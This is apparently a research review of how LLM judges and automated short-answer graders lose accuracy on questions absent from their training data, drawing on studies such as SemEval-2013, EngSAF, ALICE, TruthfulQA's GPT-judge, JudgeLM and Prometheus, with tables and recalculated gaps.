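Mistral-24B has the largest raw gap for nearly every training method, and Singh and colleagues interpret this as poorer generalisation than in the smaller models. This claim is better supported than the one about SFT, but the support comes mainly from strong mathematics responses, where Mistral-24B retains the smallest share of its gain under all three methods. On weak mathematics responses, with SFT+DPO, it retains 85% of its gain, between the figures for the two smaller models.

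The pattern is even weaker on MMLU-Pro. Mistral-24B's raw gap is larger than Ministral-8B's in all six comparisons, but after the adjustment it is larger in only three. Both backbones come from Mistral, and there is only one larger model. A difference between them could come from their pretraining data or from how well DPO worked on each, rather than from size.

A larger model could plausibly retain more details of its training problems, which would raise its score on seen questions but not on new ones. The strong mathematics results are consistent with this. Testing whether the gap between seen and new questions grows with size would require models of several sizes from one family.

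### Mathematics compared with multiple choice

For the two backbones trained on both datasets, the average adjusted gap is 5.4 points on DeepScaleR and 2.0 on MMLU-Pro. The mathematics judges also learned more, gaining 28 points on seen questions against 17 for the MMLU-Pro judges. On new questions, the mathematics judges lost 19% of their gain and the MMLU-Pro judges lost 12%. If the MMLU-Pro judges had also lost 19%, their gap would have been about 3.2 points, so their smaller gain accounts for nearly two-thirds of the difference between the gaps.

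Singh and colleagues note that MMLU-Pro depends more on knowledge and less on long reasoning, and they suggest that a judge's shelf life varies with the subject. That may be true, but the two experiments also differ in the amount of data and the number of passes over it, so comparing them can't show what caused the difference. The gap was larger in mathematics, even though that judge was trained for only three passes over its data and the MMLU-Pro judge for ten.

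### Familiar questions with unfamiliar generators

The published scores also include tests in which a judge trained on responses from one group of generators grades responses from the other, such as a judge trained on weak responses that grades strong ones. Singh and colleagues use these tests to study new generators, but they also help explain the gap between seen and new questions. If familiarity with a question only helped a judge recognise the typical responses of the generators it trained on, the gap should disappear when different generators answer the same question.

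The gap between seen and new questions shrinks but doesn't disappear when the test responses come from the group of models the judge wasn't trained on. On DeepScaleR, the average gap falls from 4.9 points to 3.4, and 17 of the 18 judges still have a positive gap. For Mistral-24B trained with DPO on weak responses, the gap falls from 8.0 to 6.8. On MMLU-Pro, the average falls from 2.8 to 2.0, and all 12 judges still have a positive gap. Much of what a judge gains from having seen a question therefore applies to answers from models it never trained on. Remembering the final answer would have that effect, but so would knowing which method works on the problem or where solutions usually go wrong.

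Judges also appear at first to do worse on responses from new generators, whether or not the questions are new. Singh and colleagues trained mathematics judges on responses from weak generators and tested them on unseen questions. Every judge scored lower on strong generators' responses than on weak ones, by 0.9 to 6.2 points, and the researchers conclude that judges aren't future-proof. But the backbone models, before any judge training, also scored lower on the strong responses, by an average of 3.5 points, compared with 3.6 for the trained judges. Strong generators' mistakes may be harder to spot, and the averages give no evidence that training on weak responses made the drop worse.

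Comparing judges on the same test gives better evidence for keeping a judge's data up to date. On strong responses to new mathematics questions, judges trained on strong responses beat judges trained on weak ones in all nine comparisons, by 4.1 points on average. The largest advantage was 7.6 points, for Ministral-8B with SFT+DPO. The paper's text gives this figure for Mistral-24B with DPO, but its table of scores shows an advantage of 4.4 points for that judge. Switching to strong training responses did little harm on older, weak responses, where scores changed by between -3.3 and +2.1 points. For MMLU-Pro, the advantage on strong responses was 1.3 to 4.4 points.

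On DeepScaleR, judges thus gain about as much from seeing the questions in training as from training on responses from the right generators, at 4 to 5 points each. Developers can usually collect new responses from those generators, but they can't train a judge on questions that haven't been written yet.

### Further training on the same questions

Training a new judge from the backbone whenever better generators appear is expensive, so Singh and colleagues tried updating existing judges. They took the mathematics judges trained with DPO on weak responses and gave each one a further training pass over strong responses to the same questions.

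They did this with two values of β, a constant in DPO that controls how far the judge can move from its starting point. A β of 1.0 keeps the judge closer to the version trained on weak responses, and 0.1 lets it move further. The table again gives seen and unseen accuracy, with the gap in brackets. For comparison, the last column shows the judge trained only on strong responses.

| Backbone and test responses | Before the update | Updated, β = 0.1 | Updated, β = 1.0 | Strong responses only |
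|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, strong | 36.62 / 33.94 (2.68) | 41.19 / 38.41 (2.78) | 39.13 / 37.22 (1.91) | 43.74 / 40.91 (2.83) |
| Ministral-8B, strong | 55.55 / 54.86 (0.69) | 60.43 / 53.13 (7.30) | 58.51 / 54.84 (3.67) | 64.69 / 59.15 (5.54) |
| Mistral-24B, strong | 72.16 / 65.36 (6.80) | 73.80 / 62.37 (11.43) | 75.45 / 66.08 (9.37) | 79.12 / 69.73 (9.39) |
| Llama-3.1-8B, weak | 43.95 / 39.41 (4.54) | 44.69 / 40.09 (4.60) | 45.43 / 40.07 (5.36) | 42.53 / 39.61 (2.92) |
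| Ministral-8B, weak | 61.04 / 56.41 (4.63) | 62.11 / 54.67 (7.44) | 59.24 / 55.28 (3.96) | 60.60 / 57.15 (3.45) |
| Mistral-24B, weak | 76.57 / 68.56 (8.01) | 73.70 / 64.45 (9.25) | 78.22 / 66.83 (11.39) | 73.75 / 66.30 (7.45) |

On strong responses, the update raised accuracy on seen questions in all six cases, by 3.3 points on average. On unseen questions, it rose by 0.6 points on average, and the direction depended on the model. Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy rose under both settings, by 4.5 and 3.3 points. Ministral-8B's accuracy fell by 1.7 points with the looser setting and didn't change with the tighter one. Mistral-24B's accuracy fell by 3.0 points with the looser setting and rose by 0.7 with the tighter one.

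The gap on strong responses therefore widened in five of the six cases, reaching 11.4 points for Mistral-24B with β at 0.1, larger than any gap in the main experiment. This is the closest the study comes to observing a judge become familiar with its questions. Further training on the same problems with new solutions made two of the three models better at grading those problems but helped little or not at all on new ones. Llama-3.1-8B was an exception, though it was also by far the weakest of the three judges and had the most room to improve.

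The results are more mixed for weak responses, which the update didn't include. Llama-3.1-8B gained slightly on both seen and unseen questions. The other two models lost 1.1 to 4.1 points on unseen questions, while their scores on seen questions rose in two cases and fell in two.

In the researchers' table of scores, judges trained from scratch only on strong responses still outscore the updated older judge on strong responses to unseen questions. With β at 1.0, the setting the researchers discuss, the lead is 3.7 points for Llama-3.1-8B, 4.3 for Ministral-8B and 3.7 for Mistral-24B. The researchers nevertheless report that the advantage largely disappears after the update. The near-zero values in their chart match a different subtraction, the updated judge minus the judge before its update. Read that way, they show how little the update helped with new questions.

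### How far the numbers can be trusted

Each question gap would have a sampling margin of roughly 2.5 points either way even if every pair came from a separate question. Fourteen of the 18 mathematics gaps exceed their margins, as do seven of the 12 MMLU-Pro gaps, a few of them barely. The true margins are wider because pairs share questions, but the paper doesn't report how many questions the 2,500 pairs in each test set cover. If the margin were 4 points, as in the earlier example with five pairs per question, 13 of the mathematics gaps would still exceed it, but only one of the MMLU-Pro gaps would.

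The finding that 29 of 30 gaps are positive is weaker evidence than 30 independent results would provide, because judges with the same backbone and dataset share their test questions. An unlucky draw of hard unseen questions would shift all of their gaps in the same direction. The backbone scores are evidence against a large imbalance in difficulty, at least for Mistral-24B. The adjusted gap has a wider margin of error than the raw one because it depends on four scores. For Mistral-24B with SFT+DPO on strong responses, the adjusted gap is 10.5 points, plus or minus about 3.6 if the judge's and backbone's results are independent, so the random choice of questions can't explain it.

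The researchers report one training run per judge. When two methods differ by only a point or two, random variation between runs could matter as much as sampling error.

The test could also understate the gap between seen and unseen questions. Both sets come from the same collections, and the paper describes no search for near-duplicates between them, so some unseen questions may be close variants of training questions. The two sets also share subjects and style. Problems from a different kind of competition, or a user's question about tax law, would differ more from the judge's training data than the unseen questions in this experiment do.

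A few of the "new" responses to seen questions may be exact copies of training responses. For one response in every 20, the generator always chose the most likely next word, so it would normally produce the same text if given the same prompt again. Because at most one in 20 of the new responses could be copies, they could add only slightly to the gap.

The backbones are small by current standards, and the newest dates from January 2025. A much larger backbone might solve most of these problems unaided and so benefit less from having seen them in training. It might also retain more of them. Mistral-24B's results on strong mathematics responses give some reason to worry about greater retention, but extrapolating from 24 billion parameters to the largest current models would be a guess.

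### Judges trained by reinforcement learning

We have so far found no replication of this experiment, and no comparison of seen and unseen questions for judges trained by reinforcement learning. The missing comparison matters because many developers now train judges this way.

The closest result is for judges of images. *Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning for Enhanced Multimodal LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) compares a judge trained by reinforcement learning with one trained by SFT on MJ-Bench, a dataset that neither judge had trained on. The reinforcement-learning judge scored 60.59 against 55.82 at judging whether an image matches its text, and 82.23 against 49.40 at judging safety. The paper attributes the SFT judge's low scores largely to the format, because MJ-Bench asks for a choice between two responses and the judge hadn't been trained to make one. Failing at a new format is different from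 failing to grade a new question. The comparison also includes no test on new responses to the training questions, so it can't show whether either judge grades new questions worse than ones seen in training.

Reinforcement learning can make a model memorize things about single questions. *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (Yue and Vance, 2026) reports 814 training runs in which models answered factual questions and a judge supplied their reward. When a judge rewarded a wrong answer, the model memorized it for that one question, but a judge's bias about a whole category carried over to new questions. One judge rejected 11 of the 12 correct training answers about capitals of former states, and the model it trained then refused to answer 98% of new questions of that kind.

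These models were learning to answer questions, which is a different task from judging answers. But a judge's reward in reinforcement learning depends only on its verdict, so it could earn as much by remembering the correct answer as by checking carefully.

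## Automated grading of student answers on old and new questions

Programs that grade short student answers usually receive a reference answer written by a teacher, so remembering the right answer to a question helps them little. They still lose accuracy on new questions, often by more points than the judge models in Singh and colleagues' study.

A typical item from a school science test asks how the pupil separated salt from water. The reference answer is "The water was evaporated, leaving the salt." If a pupil writes "The water dried up and left the salt," the program should mark this correct, even though it doesn't include the word "evaporated".

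### The SemEval-2013 test sets

*SemEval-2013 Task 7* (Dzikovska, Nielsen and colleagues, 2013) reports a competition in which nine teams built graders of this kind. The graders had to give each answer one of five labels: correct, partially correct but incomplete, contradictory, irrelevant, or outside the subject (such as "I don't know"). Easier versions of the task merged these into three or two labels.

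The organisers wanted graders that would work on any question a teacher might write, so they made separate test sets:

- Unseen answers: new answers to questions in the training data.
- Unseen questions: answers to new questions on the same subjects.
- Unseen domains: answers to questions from science topics absent from training.

A grader's question gap is the difference between its scores on unseen answers and on unseen questions. Later studies copied the design and its names, so "unseen answers" always means answers to questions seen in training.

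The answers came from two collections. Beetle has 56 questions on basic electricity and electronics, which students answered in conversation with a tutoring program. It has about 3,000 answers according to the paper's text, but the counts in the paper's table of labels add up to 5,199, of which 3,941 are for training. SciEntsBank has 197 questions from 15 science topics and 10,804 answers, of which 4,969 are for training. Only SciEntsBank has an unseen-domains set.

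The table gives weighted F1 scores on the five-label task. For each label, F1 combines how often the grader is right when it assigns the label with the share of answers deserving the label that it finds. The weighted score is the average of these F1 values, weighted by how common each label is. A perfect score is 1. The baseline is a simple program that counts the words an answer shares with the reference answer and the question.

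| Test set | Answers | Best | Median | Word-overlap baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beetle, unseen answers | 439 | 0.705 | 0.552 | 0.483 |
| Beetle, unseen questions | 819 | 0.614 | 0.445 | 0.463 |
| SciEntsBank, unseen answers | 540 | 0.625 | 0.535 | 0.435 |
| SciEntsBank, unseen questions | 733 | 0.492 | 0.397 | 0.402 |
| SciEntsBank, unseen domains | 4,562 | 0.471 | 0.422 | 0.396 |

The best score was 0.09 lower on new Beetle questions than on questions seen in training, and 0.13 lower on new SciEntsBank questions. The median score fell by 0.11 on Beetle and 0.14 on SciEntsBank. On questions from new domains, the best score fell by only another 0.02, and the median rose slightly.

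The baseline can learn very little about any one question, so it gives a rough check on difficulty, much as an untrained backbone does for a judge. Its score fell by only 2 points on Beetle and 3 on SciEntsBank, so the new questions were not much harder, and most of the loss came from what the graders had learned. On new questions in both collections, the graders' median score was below the baseline's. A teacher would have done about as well with a program that counted shared words.

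Comparing the best scores also hides how far some graders' scores fell, because different teams led on different test sets. On SciEntsBank, an entry called CoMeT fell from 0.598 on questions seen in training to 0.299 on new ones, while SoftCardinality, which led on new questions, fell only from 0.537 to 0.492.

The gap also depended on the labels. When entries could label answers only "correct" or "incorrect", the best SciEntsBank score fell by just 3 points on new questions. The best Beetle score still fell by 11 points, and no entry beat the baseline on the new Beetle questions.

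### Learned words and comparisons with the reference

The entries from the American testing organisation ETS help explain why some graders lost much more than others. Heilman and Madnani (2013) submitted three versions of one grader, described in *ETS*, which differed in their features, the measurements of an answer used to predict its label.

Run 1 compared the student's answer with the reference answer. Its features included the number of short word sequences they shared and the number of edits needed to turn one into the other. Run 2 left out most of these comparisons and learned from the words in the student's answer. If students who wrote "dried up" on the salt question usually got full marks, Run 2 could give that phrase a positive weight. Run 3 used both kinds of features and also compared each answer with student answers that graders had already marked correct.

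| Version | Beetle: unseen answers / questions (gap) | SciEntsBank: unseen answers / questions (gap) | SciEntsBank: unseen domains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run 1, comparisons | 0.552 / 0.547 (0.5) | 0.535 / 0.487 (4.8) | 0.447 |
| Run 2, words | 0.705 / 0.614 (9.1) | 0.625 / 0.356 (26.9) | 0.434 |
| Run 3, both | 0.700 / 0.586 (11.4) | 0.640 / 0.411 (22.9) | 0.414 |

Run 2 was much better than Run 1 at grading answers to questions it had trained on, but on SciEntsBank it was much worse on new questions. The phrase "dried up" is good evidence for grading answers to the salt question but useless for a question about which of two minerals is harder. A comparison with the reference answer means roughly the same thing for both questions.

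Run 2 nevertheless had the best score of any entry on new Beetle questions. All of Beetle's questions concern electricity, so words that indicate a good answer to one question may also indicate a good answer to another. A small gap would have been a poor reason to choose Run 1 for Beetle, or to choose among Singh and colleagues' judges.

The grader stored up to three weights for each word feature: one for all questions, one for the topic and one for the particular question. For a question seen in training, it added all three. For a new question on a familiar topic, it could use only the general and topic weights, and for a new topic, only the general weight. Run 2 nevertheless did better on new topics (0.434) than on new questions from familiar topics (0.356), although the baseline scored about the same on both. The topic weights may have lowered scores on familiar topics by giving weight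 to words that mattered only for other questions, but Heilman and Madnani did not test this.

All three runs also had a feature that recorded how often each label was correct for a given question. The grader could therefore take the same shortcut as the protein programs and favour each question's most common label, but only on questions from its training data.

Zesch, Levy and colleagues (2013), in *UKP-BIU*, studied the same contrast between features tied to particular words and features that are not. Their grader combined measures of text similarity with a textual entailment program, which estimates whether one text implies another. Even with the entailment program, its score in the organisers' results fell by 18 points on new Beetle questions, from 0.448 to 0.269, and by at least 19 points on new SciEntsBank questions.

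The same team did far better on a smaller task in which the grader had to check the reference answer piece by piece. For example, one reference answer was that the part of a plant that contains seeds is the fruit. The grader had to decide whether the pupil had expressed the link between "contains" and "seeds", and likewise for each other link. The best of the team's three versions scored 0.782 on seen questions, 0.765 on new questions and 0.816 in new domains. Only this team entered, and a yes-or-no decision is easier than choosing among five labels. But there was almost no gap between seen and new questions, as one would expect if the loss on new questions comes from learning what good answers to particular questions look like.

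Later work with language models supports this explanation. Wang and Ormerod (2024), in *Generative Language Models with Retrieval Augmented Generation for Automated Short Answer Scoring*, built a grader that looks up the most similar graded answers in the training data and gives them to a language model as examples. They varied what else the model received and measured accuracy on the three-label SciEntsBank task, with Claude 3 Haiku as the grader.

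| Input besides the graded examples | Seen questions | New questions | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student's answer | 72.1% | 46.8% | 25.3 |
| Student's answer and reference | 73.8% | 55.7% | 18.1 |
| Student's answer and question | 74.8% | 58.8% | 16.0 |
| All three | 76.5% | 73.1% | 3.4 |

On questions seen in training, the model graded 72% of answers correctly without being given the question or reference answer, because it could use graded answers to the same question from its training data. On new questions, this method was less accurate than marking every answer "incorrect", which would have scored 50%. Adding the question and reference answer raised accuracy by 4 percentage points on seen questions and by 26 on new ones.

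The stronger Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 78.7% on old questions and 76.9% on new ones, a drop of under 2 points. By the same measure, the ETS entry had lost almost 14. Some of the improvement could come from pretraining, since SciEntsBank had been public for about a decade. But on the five-label Beetle task, Sonnet fell from 73.6% to 22.3% on new questions, well below the 42% it would have scored by always answering "correct". Two other Claude models did about as badly. Wang and Ormerod offer no explanation, but a result this poor suggests that the setup was faulty or that examples from other questions misled the model, rather than that the new questions were hard.

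### Fine-tuned language models on newer questions

Two newer collections use the same split to test fine-tuned language models, which are closer to the trained judges of earlier sections. *I understand why I got this grade* (Aggarwal, Sil and colleagues, 2024) introduces EngSAF, a collection of 5,814 answers to 119 exam questions from 25 engineering courses. An answer counts as correct if the teacher gave it full marks, incorrect if it got none, and partially correct otherwise. The training set has 4,069 answers, and the test sets have 980 other answers to the same questions and 765 answers to new ones.

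The best model, Mistral-7B, scored 75.4% on seen questions and 58.7% on new ones, a drop of 16.7 percentage points, or 22% of the score on seen questions. The paper gives the relative drop as approximately 23%. Without the question in its input, Mistral-7B lost 18.1 points, and Llama-2-13B lost 18.8.

Aggarwal and colleagues also tried the best model on a real exam and report 92.5% accuracy. That trial covered 25 answers to each of two questions, and the experts checked the model's grades instead of grading the answers independently. People may accept a plausible grade they would not have given themselves, so the 92.5% can't be compared with the 58.7%.

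Sun, Gombert and colleagues (2026), in *ALICE*, assembled the larger collection, which is in German and contains 16,572 answers to 112 school questions in biology, chemistry, physics and mathematics. They picked 22 questions at random and kept all 3,096 answers to them out of training. They used 10,781 of the answers to the other 90 questions for training and the remaining 2,695 for testing.

Each answer has an overall mark for how well it addresses the question. Answers in the three sciences also have separate marks for the concepts the student used and for skills such as reasoning from evidence. Every question comes with a rubric, a written description of what earns each level. Sun and colleagues trained six models in two ways. In rubric matching, the model scores how well the answer fits each level's description and picks the level that fits best. In the fixed-label method, it chooses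 from the same set of labels for every question.

The table gives macro F1 as a percentage. Macro F1 is an average over the levels that counts rare and common ones equally. The score on seen questions comes before the slash, the score on new questions comes after it, and the gap is in brackets. All the models in the table received the question, the sample solution and the rubric.

| Model | Overall mark, rubric matching | Overall mark, fixed labels | Concepts, rubric matching | Skills, rubric matching |
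|---|---|---|---|---|
| XLM-RoBERTa-Long | 64.5 / 55.8 (8.7) | 65.4 / 57.7 (7.7) | 58.9 / 38.3 (20.6) | 62.9 / 46.6 (16.3) |
| mmBERT | 69.0 / 60.0 (9.0) | 71.0 / 61.6 (9.4) | 70.1 / 53.7 (16.4) | 68.6 / 56.2 (12.4) |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 73.3 / 65.9 (7.4) | 72.7 / 61.7 (11.0) | 70.5 / 56.2 (14.3) | 69.5 / 61.8 (7.7) |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 72.9 / 65.5 (7.4) | 73.6 / 63.8 (9.8) | 72.5 / 54.3 (18.2) | 70.0 / 56.6 (13.4) |
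| Llama-3.2-3B | 75.4 / 66.8 (8.6) | 74.9 / 64.8 (10.1) | 72.4 / 60.0 (12.4) | 70.0 / 65.4 (4.6) |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 76.7 / 69.5 (7.2) | 75.1 / 65.1 (10.0) | 71.0 / 57.8 (13.2) | 71.8 / 65.0 (6.8) |

All 72 gaps are positive, ranging from 4.6 to 23.7 points, including those for the fixed-label results on concepts and skills and for the versions with less context. The concept marks have the largest gaps in the table, perhaps because each question has its own list of concepts and its own description of what counts as using them.

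A written rubric for the new question narrows the gap between old and new questions. For skills, Llama-3.2-3B's gap was 16.6 points when it chose a fixed label from only the answer and sample solution, and 4.6 points when it used rubric matching with full context. But even a model given the question, the solution and the marking criteria does 7 to 11 points worse on the overall mark for new questions.

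The Llama models come in two sizes, so they also help test whether larger judges generalise worse. With rubric matching and full context, the 3-billion-parameter models had smaller gaps than the 1-billion-parameter models in five of six comparisons. When the models got only the answer and the rubric, the larger ones had bigger gaps in five of six. So size alone doesn't determine how well a judge generalises, at least among models this small.

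These test sets contain many answers but few questions. ALICE has 22 new questions, only two of them in physics. EngSAF probably has about 16, judging by its average number of answers per question, and Beetle has nine. Reliable standard errors usually require about 50 groups, far more than any of these sets has, so a few unusually hard questions could shift any of the gaps by several points. The mix of subjects in ALICE also differs between new and seen questions, with mathematics making up 16% of the answers to new questions but only 6% of the answers to seen ones.

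None of these studies reports an untrained model's separate scores on seen and new questions, which are needed to calculate an adjusted question gap. Aggarwal and colleagues tested untrained models only on answers to seen questions, while Sun and colleagues tested them only on answers to new questions. In *Performance of the Pre-Trained Large Language Model GPT-4*, Kortemeyer (2023) ran GPT-4 on the SemEval test answers but pooled the different sets.

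Small trained graders seem to lose much of their advantage over untrained models on new questions, and sometimes all of it. On the three-label SciEntsBank task, GPT-4 had a weighted F1 of 0.73 without training. Kortemeyer lists trained graders that reached 0.73 on seen questions, but none that scored above 0.64 on new ones. On Beetle, GPT-4 scored only 0.52, and some trained graders beat that even on new questions. In ALICE, GPT-5-mini without training scored 66.1 for the overall mark on new questions, 3.4 points below the best fine-tuned model.

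### A grader whose error did not rise

One system's results appear to contradict these findings. In *Beyond Human Subjectivity and Error*, Gobrecht, Tuma and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned a model on exam answers from a large German university to predict the points each answer received, where the maximum ranged from 6 to 18. Its average error was 1.40 points on the development set, which they used to decide when to stop training, and 1.32 points on new questions.

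The development set, however, also consists of unseen questions, which the researchers sampled at random and kept out of training. They therefore compare two sets of new questions, and they do not report the error on new answers to training questions. The result is compatible with a large difference in error between new and training questions, or with no difference.

Their data can show the effect of a new course. The average error was 15.6% of the available points on the main set of new questions and 18.6% on courses absent from training. In raw points the rise looks smaller, from 1.32 to 1.44, partly because the new courses had more 6-point questions, on which a grader can't be wrong by as much. The comparison somewhat understates the effect because the main set includes some questions from new courses.

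### Grades given by people

Gobrecht and colleagues also had university tutors regrade 1,600 old exam answers without seeing the official grades. The tutors differed from the official grade by 28.9% of the available points on average, and the model by 18.3%. Without the six courses where the tutors were furthest off, the figures were 22.1% and 17.7%. The model may have been closer because it had picked up local marking habits from its training on the same university's official grades, while the tutors were new to grading those courses, so the result doesn't show that the model is a better judge of the subject.

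Such marking habits probably explain part of the gap in student grading. Aggarwal and colleagues suggest that fine-tuned models did better than untrained ones partly because they had learned the teachers' biases. If one teacher gives full marks for a vague answer to a question about river basins, a model can learn this from 40 graded answers and apply it to the next one, but it learns nothing about how a different teacher will mark a question on operating systems. Singh and colleagues' judges had no marking habits to learn, because their labels came from an answer key.

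The training data also differ. ALICE has about 120 training answers per question and EngSAF about 40, while the mathematics judges of Singh and colleagues were trained on tens of thousands of problems. A model trained on only 90 questions, each repeated many times, is more likely to learn their peculiarities. For both reasons, the 17-point gap in student grading is a poor estimate of how much worse a judge would do on new mathematics problems.

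Most of these answers are also very short. In EngSAF the average answer is 26 tokens, or about 20 words, and the grader can compare it directly with a correct one. A judge of machine-written solutions may have to follow a page of algebra and find the step that fails without knowing the answer. Results on student answers give no evidence about whether that ability carries over to new problems. They do show that graders can do worse on new questions even when the correct answer is in their input, so remembering the answers to old questions is only one possible reason for a judge to do worse on new ones.

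### One model per question or one for all

A school that reuses its questions could train a separate model for each, which Saha and colleagues described as the common approach. Results from Sun and colleagues weaken the case for doing so. They trained a single model on all ten questions of ASAP-SAS, an older English collection with about 22,000 answers, and compared it with published systems that used a separate model per question. They measured quadratic weighted kappa, which is agreement with human grades corrected for chance, with larger penalties for larger errors. Their best single model averaged 79.1%, the same as the best older system, and the other older systems averaged between 72% and 78%. The single model had a more modern backbone, which may have hidden a loss from sharing one model across questions. But it could at least be tried on an eleventh question, for which the older systems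 would need a new model.

In a more direct comparison, Wang and Ormerod tested a system that uses a small search model to find similar answers before a language model does the grading. Training one search model per question gave 76.5% accuracy on seen questions, and training a single model for all questions gave 75.1%, a difference of about eight answers out of 540.

Teachers who set a new question can also grade some of the answers by hand and let the system use them as examples. Wang and Ormerod tested this by moving a fraction of the new questions' graded answers into the collection of examples that the system searches. They did not train any model further.

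| Share of the new answers already graded | New questions | New domains |
|---|---|---|
| None | 73.3% | 69.1% |
| 20% | 76.3% | 78.8% |
| 30% | 76.5% | 79.7% |
| 40% | 78.0% | 80.3% |
| 50% | 76.7% | 79.9% |

Grading a fifth of the answers raised accuracy on new questions to 76.3%, just short of the same system's 76.5% on seen questions, and accuracy in new domains went higher. The two sets together have 62 questions, so a fifth averages about 17 answers per question. Grading more than that added little. Wang and Ormerod tried nothing below 20%, so five answers per question might work nearly as well or might not help at all. The test also changed slightly each time, because it no longer included the answers they moved.

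Marking the first 17 scripts by hand is little work for an exam with 200 candidates. Hand-marking is less practical when the judge supplies a training reward, because someone would have to grade several responses to each of perhaps thousands of new questions.

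## Published test scores of released judges, and whether the questions were new

A judge doesn't have to cope with new questions if it will only grade answers to a fixed list. Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021) wrote such a list, *TruthfulQA*, with 817 questions, such as what happens if you smash a mirror, that some people get wrong because of a popular misconception. They wanted to measure how often language models repeat these misconceptions, but marking every answer by hand is slow and costly, so they trained a judge to do it.

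### A judge trained on its test questions

GPT-judge is a 6.7-billion-parameter GPT-3 model fine-tuned to label answers true or false. Lin and colleagues trained it on about 6,900 true and false answers from the benchmark's answer key and about 15,500 answers from language models, which they had marked by hand. In total, that is about 27 labeled answers per question.

"TruthfulQA: Measuring How Models Mimic Human Falsehoods" estimates how well GPT-judge would grade a new model by leaving one family of models out of the judge's training and testing it on that family's answers. The paper reports that, across four families each left out in turn, the judge agreed with the human marks 90% to 96% of the time. Agreement was 90% for UnifiedQA, even though that family has a different design from the others and writes very different answers. On answers written by a person, the judge agreed with the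 human marks 89.5% of the time.

In the full results, GPT-judge's accuracy ranges from 79.8% to 96.2% across 19 combinations of model and prompt, and is lowest for GPT-3 with a prompt that produces long answers. How impressive a score is also depends on how many of the answers were true. GPT-judge scored 89.5% on the human participant's answers, but 94% of those answers were true, so a judge that marked everything true would have scored higher. On the largest UnifiedQA model's answers, GPT-judge scored 91%, while marking everything true would have scored only 54%.

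All of these scores are on questions seen in training. In an appendix, Lin and colleagues explain that GPT-judge has "no need to generalize to new questions", so they always included all 817 questions in its training data. Even when they left out a model family's answers, the judge had trained on 10 to 17 other model answers to each question.

Training a judge on a benchmark's own questions is a sound design when the benchmark is fixed, because the judge only has to grade answers to those questions. It is useful, for example, for the judge to remember that "seven years of bad luck" is a false answer to the question about breaking a mirror.

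The accuracy figures don't show how well GPT-judge would grade answers to a question outside the benchmark's 817, such as a new one about black cats. It would have no marked answers to that question to learn from and would have to rely on the knowledge already in its backbone, the 6.7-billion-parameter GPT-3. It could grade badly, since that model answered only 24% of the benchmark's questions truthfully. Judging an answer may be easier than producing one, but anyone using GPT-judge on other questions would need to mark some answers by hand first.

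### JudgeLM on its own questions and on PandaLM's

General-purpose judges are meant to grade answers to any question, so their developers usually test them on questions held out of training. Zhu and colleagues used 100,000 of JudgeLM's 105,000 questions for training and the other 5,000 for validation. They drew only one pair of answers for each question, so no question appeared in both sets.

The paper states that its training and validation sets cover the same categories but share no identical samples. The same question could still appear in both sets with different answers. The questions came from four public collections, and the paper describes filters for bad reference answers but no search for reworded questions. The validation questions are probably mostly new, but some may be close variants of training questions.

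Zhu and colleagues also tested JudgeLM on the test set of PandaLM, another fine-tuned judge. The table gives percentage agreement with the labels for judges given no reference answer.

| Judge | JudgeLM's validation set | PandaLM's test set | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| JudgeLM-7B | 81.1 | 65.1 | 16.0 |
| JudgeLM-13B | 84.3 | 69.0 | 15.4 |
| JudgeLM-33B | 89.0 | 75.2 | 13.9 |
| GPT-3.5 | 73.8 | 63.0 | 10.9 |
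| PandaLM-7B | 68.6 | 59.3 | 9.4 |

PandaLM's test set seems to be harder than JudgeLM's validation set for every judge, so a failure to generalise may not explain all of JudgeLM's 14 to 16 point drop between the two. GPT-3.5 lost 11 points without being fine-tuned on either dataset, and PandaLM lost 9 even though the test set was its own. PandaLM's test set is perhaps harder because its labels came from people, while JudgeLM's came from GPT-4. About half of its questions (49%) also belong to types that JudgeLM's validation set lacks, such as summarizing and business. JudgeLM lost 3 to 5 points more than GPT-3.5, and new kinds of question or a different source of labels could account for all of that difference.

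Both sets consist of questions held out of JudgeLM's training, so the drop doesn't show a difference between training questions and new ones. The paper doesn't report how JudgeLM grades new answers to its training questions.

An adjusted gap would be hard to interpret here, too, because much of the gain from training came from learning to answer in the right format. The untrained 13-billion-parameter backbone failed to produce a usable pair of scores for 77% of the validation questions. Training on more questions also improved grading on new ones. A basic 7-billion-parameter version's agreement with GPT-4 on the validation set rose from 75.9% with 3,500 training samples to 83.7% with 100,000.

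### Prometheus and new marking criteria

*Prometheus* (Kim, Shin and colleagues, 2023) examines a different kind of novelty. Its judge marks a single response from 1 to 5 using a reference answer and a user-supplied rubric, such as whether a message is formal enough to send to one's boss. GPT-4 wrote almost all of the training data, which has 1,000 rubrics, 20 questions for each rubric and five responses to each question.

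Half of the main test set is 1,000 new questions with rubrics from training, and the other half is 1,000 new questions with 50 new rubrics. Both halves use new questions, so comparing them measures the effect of new rubrics but not of new questions. The table gives the correlation between each model's marks and the labels, where 1 is perfect agreement. The last three columns cover outside benchmarks.

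| Model | Seen rubrics | New rubrics | Vicuna Bench | MT Bench | Flask Eval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-Chat-13B (the backbone) | 0.441 | 0.450 | 0.211 | −0.020 | 0.265 |
| Prometheus-13B | 0.861 | 0.860 | 0.466 | 0.473 | 0.467 |
| GPT-4 (June 2023) | 0.742 | 0.743 | 0.925 | 0.952 | 0.835 |

Prometheus-13B's correlation was almost the same on new rubrics as on seen ones, and the 7-billion-parameter version's was only 0.013 lower. When Kim and colleagues trained the smaller version without rubrics in its input, its correlation was 0.837 on seen rubrics and 0.745 on new ones. As with the graders of student answers, the judge's performance fell less on new material when its input included the marking criteria.

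On the outside benchmarks, the correlation fell by almost half. Kim and colleagues suggest that this is because the outside questions are short, while their own are long and detailed. The labels were also produced differently. For the Prometheus data, GPT-4 wrote each response to deserve a particular mark, which became the label. For the outside benchmarks, ordinary models wrote the responses and GPT-4 marked them afterwards.

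Prometheus may outperform GPT-4 on its own test set because it learned to recognize how GPT-4 writes responses meant to earn a particular mark. When GPT-4 graded such responses, its marks correlated at only 0.74 with the marks it had been aiming for when it wrote them. Prometheus trained on 100,000 of these responses, so it could have learned what GPT-4's deliberate attempts at a 2 or 3 look like, which would be of little use for grading anything else.

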